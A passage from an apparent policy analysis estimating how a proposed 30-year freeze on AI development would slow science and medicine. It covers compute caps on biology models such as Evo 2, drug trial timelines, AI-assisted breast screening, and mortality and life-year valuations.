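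Evo 2, a model trained on DNA by the Arc Institute and its partners, also builds on language research. Its network design descends from *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which proposed an alternative to attention that needs less computation and tested it on encyclopaedia articles, books and other text. The design suits DNA because the sequences that control a gene may lie far from it, and ordinary attention needs a great deal of computation on long sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the newest version of the design trains up to 1.3 times as fast as a well-tuned transformer on sequences of 16,000 letters and up to three times as fast on sequences of a million.

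The transformer was first used in AlphaFold 2 about three years after it was invented. Modern diffusion models date from 2020 and were used in AlphaFold 3 four years later, and Hyena was used in Evo 2 after two years. These are successes picked with hindsight, and other methods may take much longer to find a scientific use. But they suggest that a narrow freeze would do little harm to specialised science at first. Researchers would spend the first several years applying general methods invented before 2027. A shortage of new methods would appear in the 2030s, when researchers would otherwise have begun to use methods invented after that date.

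### Biology models and the training limits

The training limits in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also apply to scientific models. Developers would need approval to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP and an exemption above 10^24 FLOP.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each core performs at most about 6.2 × 10^13 operations a second, so training used at most about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If the cores ran at 40 per cent of top speed, it used about 3 × 10^21. Anyone could train such a model during the freeze without permission.

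The larger models work more like chatbots. Developers train them to predict missing or subsequent letters in huge numbers of protein or DNA sequences, then apply them to many tasks.

| Model | Trained on | Training FLOP | Treatment under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures and sequences | At most 7.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
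| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Prohibited without an exemption |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Prohibited without an exemption |

The figure for ESM3 comes from its developers' paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). It is only 7 per cent above the cap, so a slightly shorter training run would have been legal. Evo 2 is well over the cap. Its total is calculated from the usual six operations per parameter for each letter of DNA (6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion), and Brixi and colleagues leave out the extra operations that long sequences require. To stay under the cap, they would have had to stop training after about 4.1 trillion letters, less than half the number they used.

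They also trained a smaller Evo 2 with 6.5 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion letters, which took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP and would have needed only approval. The larger version was more sensitive to deletions in some small RNA genes, and its scores tracked the stability of RNA molecules more closely. Users seem to value these improvements. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports that, after a year, one public platform had received over six million requests for the large model and over two million for the small one.

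Biologists would keep ESM3 and Evo 2 during a freeze that began in 2027, but they could not train them much further because the agreement limits additional training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. That is enough to train the large version of Evo 2 on about 410 billion more DNA letters, or 4 per cent of its original training. Biologists would mostly have to train smaller, separate models on the genomes of species sequenced in the 2030s and 2040s.

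More specialised tools are further below the cap, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much training computation as specialised models such as AlphaFold. Training computation for the largest specialised models has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 (with a wide interval, 1.1 to 7.4). At the central rate, the successor to a model that takes 10^23 FLOP today would reach the cap in three years.

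### Would an exemption work?

The agreement allows exemptions from the cap for any activity that the head of its technical body considers safe, and a successor to Evo 2 might qualify. The laboratory would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse.

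Even then, the laboratory could use only techniques on the approved list. If a freeze had begun before 2023, Hyena would not have been on it. To add it, officials would have had to approve a design that trains a large language model up to three times as fast on long inputs. Scher and colleagues treat a threefold saving as a year's algorithmic progress. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025), which presents the latest version of Hyena, recommends such designs for text processed one character or byte at a time, as well as for DNA.

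*A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the protein model Ankh achieved strong results with less computation through training and design choices made for proteins. A narrow freeze should allow that work. MegaFold, which Supercomputing System AI Lab's *MegaFold* (2025) presents as a system for making AlphaFold 3's training more efficient, is harder to classify. AlphaFold 3 shares attention and diffusion with general-purpose AI, so some of the savings might transfer. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same doubt, because chatbot developers also want their models to handle longer inputs with fewer computing resources.

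Officials would have to decide what "general-purpose" means. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in that category alongside the leading chatbots, because both biological models serve many tasks in biology. The agreement concerns general cognitive ability, which a model of DNA doesn't obviously have. By that standard, both models count as applications.

Officials may also treat biology less leniently than the agreement implies. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because of the risk of engineered pathogens. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six. Officials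 who share that worry about pathogens might hesitate to exempt the models that biologists most want to enlarge.

A technical body could allow larger scientific models by granting more exemptions, but approving new general methods would permit the very research the freeze is meant to stop.

### If the freeze had begun in 2022

One way to look for losses that nobody would list in advance is a backcast, which means imagining that the policy had started earlier and asking what would be missing now. Suppose the 30-year freeze had begun at the end of 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month earlier and had finished the main training of GPT-4 but not yet released it. AlphaFold 2 had been available for more than a year.

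The frozen world would have kept AlphaFold 2 and its public database of predicted structures. Under a narrow freeze, it could probably also have had AlphaFold 3, because diffusion models already existed. It would not have had Evo 2 in its present form, because Evo 2 builds on Hyena, an architecture that appeared in February 2023. Biologists could have built a slower version from transformers if they had obtained an exemption for its size.

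The general-purpose models that followed would be missing entirely. They needed training runs far above the cap and new methods, especially reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. By late 2026 such models had produced results that no specialised mathematical tool had come close to:

- The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was proved with AI in November 2026.
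- OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), it implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of reach for any fast method, unless P equals NP.
- Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs in November that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.
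- Anthropic's Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, as the company reported in October in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

Under a freeze, mathematicians might still have proved the three theorems, but later. A crude rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives a rough idea of the delay. If a problem has been open for *T* years and nobody knows how close it is to a solution, the chance that someone solves it in the next *D* years is *D* / (*T* + *D*). A freeze from the end of 2022 to the end of 2052 would end 26 years after these proofs. Over those 26 years, the rule gives a 13 per cent chance of a proof for the Riemann hypothesis, 36 per cent for VP ≠ VNP and 52 per cent for the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002. The rule ignores what experts know about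 the problems, but it makes a delay of decades plausible for at least some of them.

Waiting for the theorems would have done little practical harm. Many researchers already worked on the assumption that they were true, so the proofs mainly add certainty and new techniques. Software verification has more direct uses. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and few organisations could afford such work. The new software proofs cover narrower properties. Some establish, for example, that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Still, they cover software that nobody was likely to verify by hand.

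A narrow freeze would have done little to preserve this work. A laboratory could have asked for permission to build a specialised theorem prover, but training a model to construct long arguments is hard to separate from training it to reason. Supporters of a halt would cite this link as the reason for it. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI systems can automate AI research, and a system that can settle the Unique Games Conjecture is clearly closer to that than anything available in 2022. They would consider the lost proofs an unavoidable result of the policy, but the loss of a protein model a mistake in drafting it.

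The backcast gives good reason to distrust any list of losses made in advance. In December 2022 few people would have listed the Riemann hypothesis, and a list made today for 2027 to 2056 will have similar gaps. But the backcast does not provide a rate of discovery for the next 30 years. Spending on AI grew exceptionally fast between 2022 and 2026, and that growth has to slow. The examples are also the most striking ones available, chosen in hindsight. And much of the progress came from bigger training runs, so the backcast reflects the combined effect of the cap and the research ban.

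### Reasons to expect a smaller loss

Outside mathematics, the evidence that better AI speeds up discovery is weaker than the headlines suggest. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5 per cent as AI spread, apparently because researchers moved towards questions that already had plenty of data.

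The threefold difference is a poor measure of how much a freeze would slow discovery. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may be more likely to use AI, and papers are only loosely related to discoveries. The study also covers AI tools going back decades. It compares scientists who use AI with scientists who don't, while a freeze would leave everyone with the tools of 2026 and prevent only later improvements.

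The number of new materials reported can be a poor measure of useful knowledge gained. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found about 380,000 stable new crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the work in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Also in 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that it had made no new compounds, often because its software had misidentified known compounds as new. Using either figure as a yearly rate of discovery would have greatly overestimated the benefit lost to a freeze.

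Evo 2 has faced similar doubts. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* pointed out that nobody had made any of its generated genomes in a laboratory and tested whether they worked in living cells. Some of the model's test results might also reflect memory of similar sequences in the training data. There has been some progress since. The Arc Institute describes the design of a genome for a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as a proof of concept, though that genome has only 11 genes. The model's many downloads show that biologists are interested in it, but not how much they have discovered with it.

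Experiments also limit what better AI can do. AlphaFold 2 learned from around 100,000 protein structures, each of which had taken researchers months or years to determine. Researchers would continue to determine structures during a freeze. According to Epoch AI, the main public archive of these structures grew by 6.5 per cent in a year. At that rate it would grow more than sixfold in 30 years, giving existing methods far more data to learn from.

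The opposing argument is that larger general models keep outperforming specialized ones. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* argues that generalist models trained on varied data are overtaking specialists in many fields, and Latent Space's *ESM: The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins* describes protein models whose accuracy on structure and function improves predictably with computation. EvolutionaryScale was promoting its own product, but AlphaFold 3's move to a general method fits the same pattern. The losses from a freeze would probably be largest in mathematics and software, where a computer can check a result immediately, and smallest in fields where each idea needs a long experiment.

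### From slower AI to slower science

In the 30-year example, AI is 21 years behind the baseline by the end of 2056. Science would be much less than 21 years behind, because most of its progress does not depend on AI getting better. The size of its delay depends on how much improvements in AI after 2026 would have sped it up.

Suppose that each year on the baseline, better AI raises the pace of discovery by a fraction *b* of the pace science would have with 2026 AI. After *t* years, the baseline is faster by *b* × *t*. Science in the frozen world is faster by only *b* × (1 − *a*) × *t*, where *a* is again the share of AI progress that the freeze stops, so the gap is *a* × *b* × *t*. Over a freeze of *D* years, the gap adds up to a loss of *a* × *b* × *D*² / 2 years of discovery at the 2026 pace, so doubling the length of the freeze quadruples the loss.

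| Yearly rise in pace, *b* | Pace of discovery in 2056 on the baseline | Loss if AI falls 21 years behind | Loss if AI falls 30 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 1.06 times 2026 pace | 0.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 percentage point | 1.3 times | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 5 percentage points | 2.5 times | 15.8 years | 22.5 years |

The middle row is the central case for the broad freeze. Its value of *b* is a judgement, because no study measures the effect of future AI on the whole of science. Someone impressed by the proofs of 2026 could reasonably choose the bottom row, and someone who expects AI to take over most research would choose a still higher value. The disputes over materials and genomes support a lower value.

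A bad number could easily enter this calculation. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. Leading economists praised the paper, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. If an analyst had assumed that better AI would raise the pace of all science by 44 per cent by 2056, the formula would have given a loss of 4.6 years. That result would have looked sensible because it is close to the central case, even though it relied on a study that nobody should use.

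For the narrow freeze, *b* should include only gains from general-purpose models and from methods invented outside the scientist's own field. If those make up half the total, the central estimate of the loss falls from 3.2 years of discovery to 1.6. The history of AlphaFold and Evo 2 suggests that half may be too low for biology, and for mathematics the share is probably close to 100%.

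## Lives and healthy years lost to slower medicine

In the central case, a broad freeze leaves science 3.2 years of discovery behind by the end of 2056. Patients would feel the effect later, because a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Researchers spend much of that time watching how patients respond, which better AI can do little to speed up. The effect on health therefore depends on which steps AI shortens, and on whether the AI of 2026 would shorten them just as much.

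### From a biological idea to a treated patient

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein that seems to help cause a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target and test them in cells and animals until they find one fit to try in people. Three phases of human trials follow. The trial sizes and lengths below are typical figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

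| Step | Usual length | Where AI can help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Ranking targets, designing molecules | Tests in cells and animals |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | Picking molecules that behave well in the body | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Picking patients likely to respond | Recruitment and follow-up |
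| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Planning the trial | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Approval and delivery | Varies widely | Preparing documents | Review, manufacture, budgets, staff |

AI has saved the most time in the first row. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, reports that it takes 13 months on average to choose a drug candidate, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. That would save about one and a half to three years per drug.

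Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company's software proposed both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that phase 1 began in 2022, roughly 30 months after the software picked the target. The first phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026, and one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after that if all goes well.

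The whole path would then take 10 or 11 years. If a much better AI had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, patients would get rentosertib a year and a half sooner. The phase 3 trial alone will take about twice that long, and software can't shorten the year for which each patient must be observed. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's announcement, the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres for 52 weeks each to measure how fast their lung capacity declines.

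Recruitment can take longer than follow-up. Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, and is testing it in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The first patient received it in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

After a drug is developed, someone has to pay for it and get it to patients. Many people still die of treatable diseases because they live far from a clinic or can't afford the medicine. A freeze would not cause those deaths, so an estimate of the harm from a freeze should exclude them unless better AI would have gotten the medicine to those patients.

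### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

A drug company could also gain from AI if fewer of its candidates failed. The most widely cited figures come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with phase 1 results had succeeded (87.5 per cent), but only 4 of the 10 with phase 2 results had (40 per cent).

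Whether 40 per cent is an improvement depends on the baseline. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an analysis by the data company PitchBook that puts the current industry average at 29 per cent in phase 2 and 40 to 65 per cent in phase 1. Other reviewers put the historical phase 2 rate at about 40 per cent, which would mean no improvement. Ten drugs are also too few to settle the question, because with 4 successes the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 12 to 74 per cent.

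The results may differ between phases because the phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule, how long it lasts and whether it does harm, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target makes patients better. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI is good at producing molecules that behave well in the body but does not yet reduce the risk that the biological hypothesis is wrong. Even the phase 1 result may overstate AI's contribution. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* relays an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes chose well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway.

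The sample has other weaknesses. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies supplied many of the outcomes themselves and that they use "AI-discovered" for anything from one computer-assisted step to a fully automated design. Newer counts have the same problem. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference analysis of 117 AI-enabled drugs, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and only 8 had completed phase 2. The older study counted 10 that had completed phase 2, presumably because the two teams used different definitions. IntuitionLabs is a consultancy that sells AI services to the industry, but its survey includes many failures, such as DSP-1181, generally considered the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its makers finished the exploratory research in under 12 months, compared with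 an average of about four and a half years, but abandoned the drug two years after the trials began.

If the figures are taken at face value, phase 1 success would rise from 50 to 87.5 per cent. With phase 2 success still at 40 per cent, the share of candidates that survive both phases would rise from 20 to 35 per cent. According to ProMarket, Boston Consulting Group, which carried out the 2024 analysis, called the net effect positive but modest, and had to assume that phase 3 success would stay at its historical level. No drug on the usual lists of AI discoveries had full FDA approval by October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* finds that such drugs have advanced through trials at about the same rate as others, and suggests that AI's main benefit may be faster work before trials start. Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the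 clinic?* that the phase 1 advantage might not last, citing a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI and that failed in an early trial.

Rentosertib has the most encouraging phase 2 result of any drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a double-blind trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Across the three doses, 72 to 83 per cent of patients had an adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on placebo. Patients who stopped taking the drug did so mostly because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

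Lung capacity, a secondary measure, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). News reports usually give the two averages without the intervals. The difference between the groups is about 119 millilitres, with a rough interval from −10 to 250, so chance could explain it. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is too uncertain to use for counting lives saved.

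All of these drugs came from existing methods, which would remain available under a freeze. Chemists designed rentosertib's molecule around 2021, and because trials take so long, almost any drug that reaches patients before the mid-2030s will have started development with AI from 2026 or earlier. A freeze would do its damage later, if it prevented the development of AI that could predict which targets matter before trials begin. Raising phase 2 success from 40 to 60 per cent would produce 50 per cent more drugs from the same number of trials. Nobody knows whether that would take better algorithms or mainly more patient data, which researchers could keep collecting under a freeze.

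### Breast screening with the software of 2021

The evidence for AI is firmer in diagnosis, where it can help patients without a new drug. The largest test is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

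The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the upper limit of 18 per cent narrowly met that test.

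Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The evidence is stronger that screening with AI caught a larger share of the cancers present (80.5 per cent against 73.8). Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses of the trial, which found that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do and that screening detected 29 per cent more cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and none of these results measures deaths.

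A freeze from 2027 would take away none of this. The software dates from 2021 or earlier, and every health service in the world could adopt it during the freeze. Under a narrow freeze the software might keep improving, since a network that reads mammograms is highly specialised. Evidence also arrives slowly. In this trial, nearly five years passed between the first woman's screening and the final paper, mostly because the researchers had to wait for missed cancers to appear, and by then the software was several generations old.

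### Clinics that can run only small models

A hospital in Stockholm can rent computing power from a data centre, but a rural clinic with an unreliable connection may need a model that runs on a laptop or a phone. Such a clinic can use AI only if the model is efficient enough to run on those devices. Suppose a model good enough to advise a nurse costs $1 per consultation in 2026. If better algorithms cut the price to a third each year, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated for recent years, the same advice would cost about 4 cents in 2029, whereas under a freeze the price would stay much closer to $1.

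Further training could still improve the small models of 2026 for the clinic's use. Scher and colleagues would allow 10^23 FLOP of it. For a model with eight billion parameters, which a good laptop can run, that is enough to train on about two trillion words or word fragments, at the usual six operations per parameter for each one (10^23 / (6 × 8 billion)). A health ministry could therefore train the model thoroughly on local languages, treatment guidelines and patient records. But it would have to use known techniques, and without better techniques, some of what a large model can do may not fit into a small one.

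Of the medical losses, the loss of better diagnostic advice from small models is the one a narrow freeze would do least to prevent. A method for making small models more capable would improve chatbots as well as diagnostic assistants, so officials would probably class it as general-purpose and restrict it. This might still cause few deaths. A clinic without antibiotics, blood tests or a nurse gains little from better advice, and models soon become good enough for common illnesses. The loss would be largest where good advice was the only thing missing.

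### Could better AI break the trial bottleneck?

Everything so far describes AI as a tool for drug designers and radiologists, but the largest forecasts depend on AI taking over the research. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. That is roughly a tenfold pace, whereas the central case for science ends at 1.3 times the 2026 pace.

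Amodei argues that biology advances through a small number of breakthroughs, such as cheap gene sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that a few very able people make a disproportionate share of them. He thinks millions of AI researchers at that level could make many more. He accepts that experiments and trials take time, but thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and long follow-up to see any effect. A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial. He also expects better AI to simulate biology well enough to replace some experiments.

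The journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar case in "The costs of caution" (2023). About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that advanced enough medicine could prevent. If AI could do the work of the best biomedical researchers, the world might go from having tens of thousands of them to having the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then think there is a good chance of one within years of such an AI being built. Piper still wants AI development to slow down, because a catastrophe would be permanent.

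Even on Piper's assumptions, a 30-year freeze would delay the cancer cure by about as long as it delayed AI, not until 2200, because research would resume in 2057. That delay is 21 years in the worked example and 30 at most. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a 21-year delay in a complete cure would mean about 210 million people dying earlier than they otherwise would. Assuming a delay from 2040 to 2200 would instead give 1.6 billion.

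Critics of these forecasts reply that medicine is not short of researchers, and they often cite the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after a trial in about 30,000 people. Factories then needed many more months to supply the world. Amodei can cite the same case in reply, because the trials took less than a year when the vaccine had a strong effect, the disease spread fast and governments were willing to pay for factories in advance.

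Few diseases offer those conditions, and a strong effect that shows quickly evidently isn't enough to make development fast. After 16 weeks on zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or nearly clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. Its discoverers identified the compound in 2020 using physics-based simulation and machine learning. The FDA gave it a priority review, and a decision is due in early 2027, six or seven years after the discovery.

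A longer record also supports the critics. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* describes this 80-fold decline as Eroom's law (Moore's law spelt backwards). Computers became vastly cheaper over the same decades, but that was not enough to make drugs cheap. None of those computers could reason about biology, though, so the record is strong evidence against expecting much from slightly better tools and weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast for a new kind of researcher.

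Trial reforms could remove some of the delay without any new AI. Phases 2 and 3 typically take 6.7 years when run in sequence. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* models a combined design that takes 37 months, based on an ALS trial in which several drugs share sites and a placebo group. That would save more than three and a half years, which is more than Insilico saves by designing molecules faster. The figure comes from a single disease and won't hold for every disease, but a freeze would not prevent such reforms. If governments facing a freeze pursued them harder, they could recover part of the loss.

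Amodei's forecast assumes AI that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which is close to the superintelligence the freeze is supposed to prevent. Anyone who counts losing a tenfold speedup in medical progress as a harm of the freeze must therefore count avoiding the danger from those same systems as a benefit. It would be inconsistent to count only the smaller risk from a modest tool.

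### What a longer life is worth

Economists compare lost health with other losses by asking what people would pay to avoid it. Governments use one such figure, the value of a statistical life, when deciding how much to spend on safety. In the United States it is about $10 million per death avoided. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

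This figure suits a new crash barrier better than a new drug. The barrier typically saves people with decades ahead of them, while most patients who benefit from medicine are old. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel dealt with the difference in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006). In simplified form, the value of a person's remaining life in their model is

V = Σ S(t) × v(t) / (1 + r)^t

where S(t) is the chance of being alive *t* years from now, v(t) is what a year of life is worth to the person at that point, given their income and health, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. A drug that lowers death rates raises S(t) in later years. One that relieves an illness raises v(t). Adding up the change in V over everyone affected, including people not yet born, gives the value of the drug.

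Cures make each other more valuable, since preventing a heart attack is worth more if the patient isn't about to die of cancer. Murphy and Topel estimated that a permanent 1 per cent fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans. They valued Americans' gains in life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 at about $95 trillion, then subtracted $34 trillion for the growth in medical spending. An estimate of the losses from a freeze needs the same subtraction, because the delayed treatments would also have cost money.

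Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair applied this approach to ageing itself in *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021). They found that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. Keeping people healthy for more of their lives was worth more than making them live longer. Slowing ageing was also worth more than eliminating any single disease, because someone who avoids cancer but keeps ageing soon develops another illness.

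The $38 trillion is the value of having the extra year rather than never having it. A freeze would only delay the treatment, so the figure is not the cost of that delay. The estimate also assumes that the treatment exists and works, which no trial has yet shown for ageing in humans.

### The 30-year example in deaths and life-years

About 62 million people die each year. Worldwide, death rates at a given age have fallen by roughly 1.5 per cent a year since 1950. Suppose they keep falling at that pace under the freeze but would have fallen by 1.7 per cent a year on the baseline, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. If the frozen world has 62 million deaths every year, the baseline has about 62 / 1.002^*t* million in year *t*. The gap is about 120,000 deaths in the first year and 3.6 million in the thirtieth. Over the whole freeze, about 56 million deaths come earlier than they would have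 on the baseline.

With a slowdown of 1 percentage point, the total is about 260 million. For the total to be that high, AI without the freeze would have to raise the yearly decline from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent from the first year, on top of what medicine, public health and rising incomes otherwise achieve.

Both numbers are illustrative, because no study has measured how far better AI would reduce death rates over 30 years. The estimate for science suggests that even 0.2 points may be high. In the central case, the broad freeze leaves discovery about 0.8 years behind after 15 years and 3.2 years behind after 30. If new discoveries caused the whole 1.5 per cent yearly fall in death rates, and patients benefited from them at once, that delay would bring forward about 31 million deaths. If each discovery took ten years to reach patients, the total by 2056 would be about 9 million. The 0.2-point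 case therefore assumes either that AI helps medicine more than it helps science as a whole or that it does a lot of good through diagnosis and care.

Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The world's population is ageing, so annual deaths will probably rise above 62 million. The harm would also continue after research resumed. In the 0.2-point case, the frozen world would still have 3.6 million more deaths a year at the end of 2056. If it closed that gap steadily over the next 20 years, another 36 million deaths would come early.

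The estimate should include only the part of the decline in death rates that depends on AI improving after 2026. Vaccines, cleaner air, less smoking and the drugs already in trials would go on saving lives under a freeze. Crediting AI with the whole decline would make the figure much larger. If death rates fell by 1.5 per cent a year in the baseline and did not fall at all under the freeze, the same method would give about 380 million deaths.

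The deaths that faster medicine prevents are also only postponed. A man whom a better drug saves from a heart attack in 2040 may die of cancer in 2050. Total deaths by 2056 would therefore differ by fewer than 56 million between the two worlds, because many of the people saved on the baseline would have died of something else by then. The better measure is how much longer those people live. If they gained ten years each on average, people would lose 560 million life-years under the freeze in the smaller case.

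Dividing the American value of a statistical life by about 40 remaining years gives $250,000 per life-year. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level, so scaling by income gives about $40,000. The choice between them is partly ethical, because the lower figure reflects what people can pay, while using the higher one means valuing a year of life equally everywhere.

| Slowdown in the yearly fall in mortality | 0.2 points | 1 point |
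|---|---|---|
| Deaths that come earlier, 2027 to 2056 | 56 million | 260 million |
| Lower life expectancy by 2056 | 0.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Life-years lost, at 10 per death | 560 million | 2.6 billion |
| Value at $40,000 per life-year | $22 trillion | $104 trillion |
| Value at $250,000 per life-year | $140 trillion | $650 trillion |

The row on life expectancy uses the rule that an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age. After 30 years at 0.2 points, death rates are 6 per cent higher than on the baseline, which is equivalent to being 0.7 years older. The dollar figures are undiscounted 30-year totals, and discounting at 3 per cent a year would roughly halve them. Valuing each of the 56 million deaths at the full $10 million would give $560 trillion, 25 times the lower valuation.

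The table leaves out illness that does not kill. Zasocitinib may never prevent a death, but it spares people years of painful skin, and Scott, Ellison and Sinclair's results suggest that such gains are worth a great deal. Health economists measure these gains by weighting each year of life by its quality. Raising a patient from 80 to 90 per cent of full health for ten years, for example, counts as one extra healthy year. If better AI added as many healthy years in this way as it did by lengthening life, the totals would double.

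A narrow freeze would cause fewer early deaths, because drug designers and makers of diagnostic software could keep improving their own methods. If it halved the slowdown to 0.1 points, about 29 million people would die early instead of 56 million. At the 1-point rate, narrowing the freeze would help much less, because gains that large would have to come from AI that does most of the research itself, which both versions of the freeze would stop.

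## Weather forecasts, climate models and energy use

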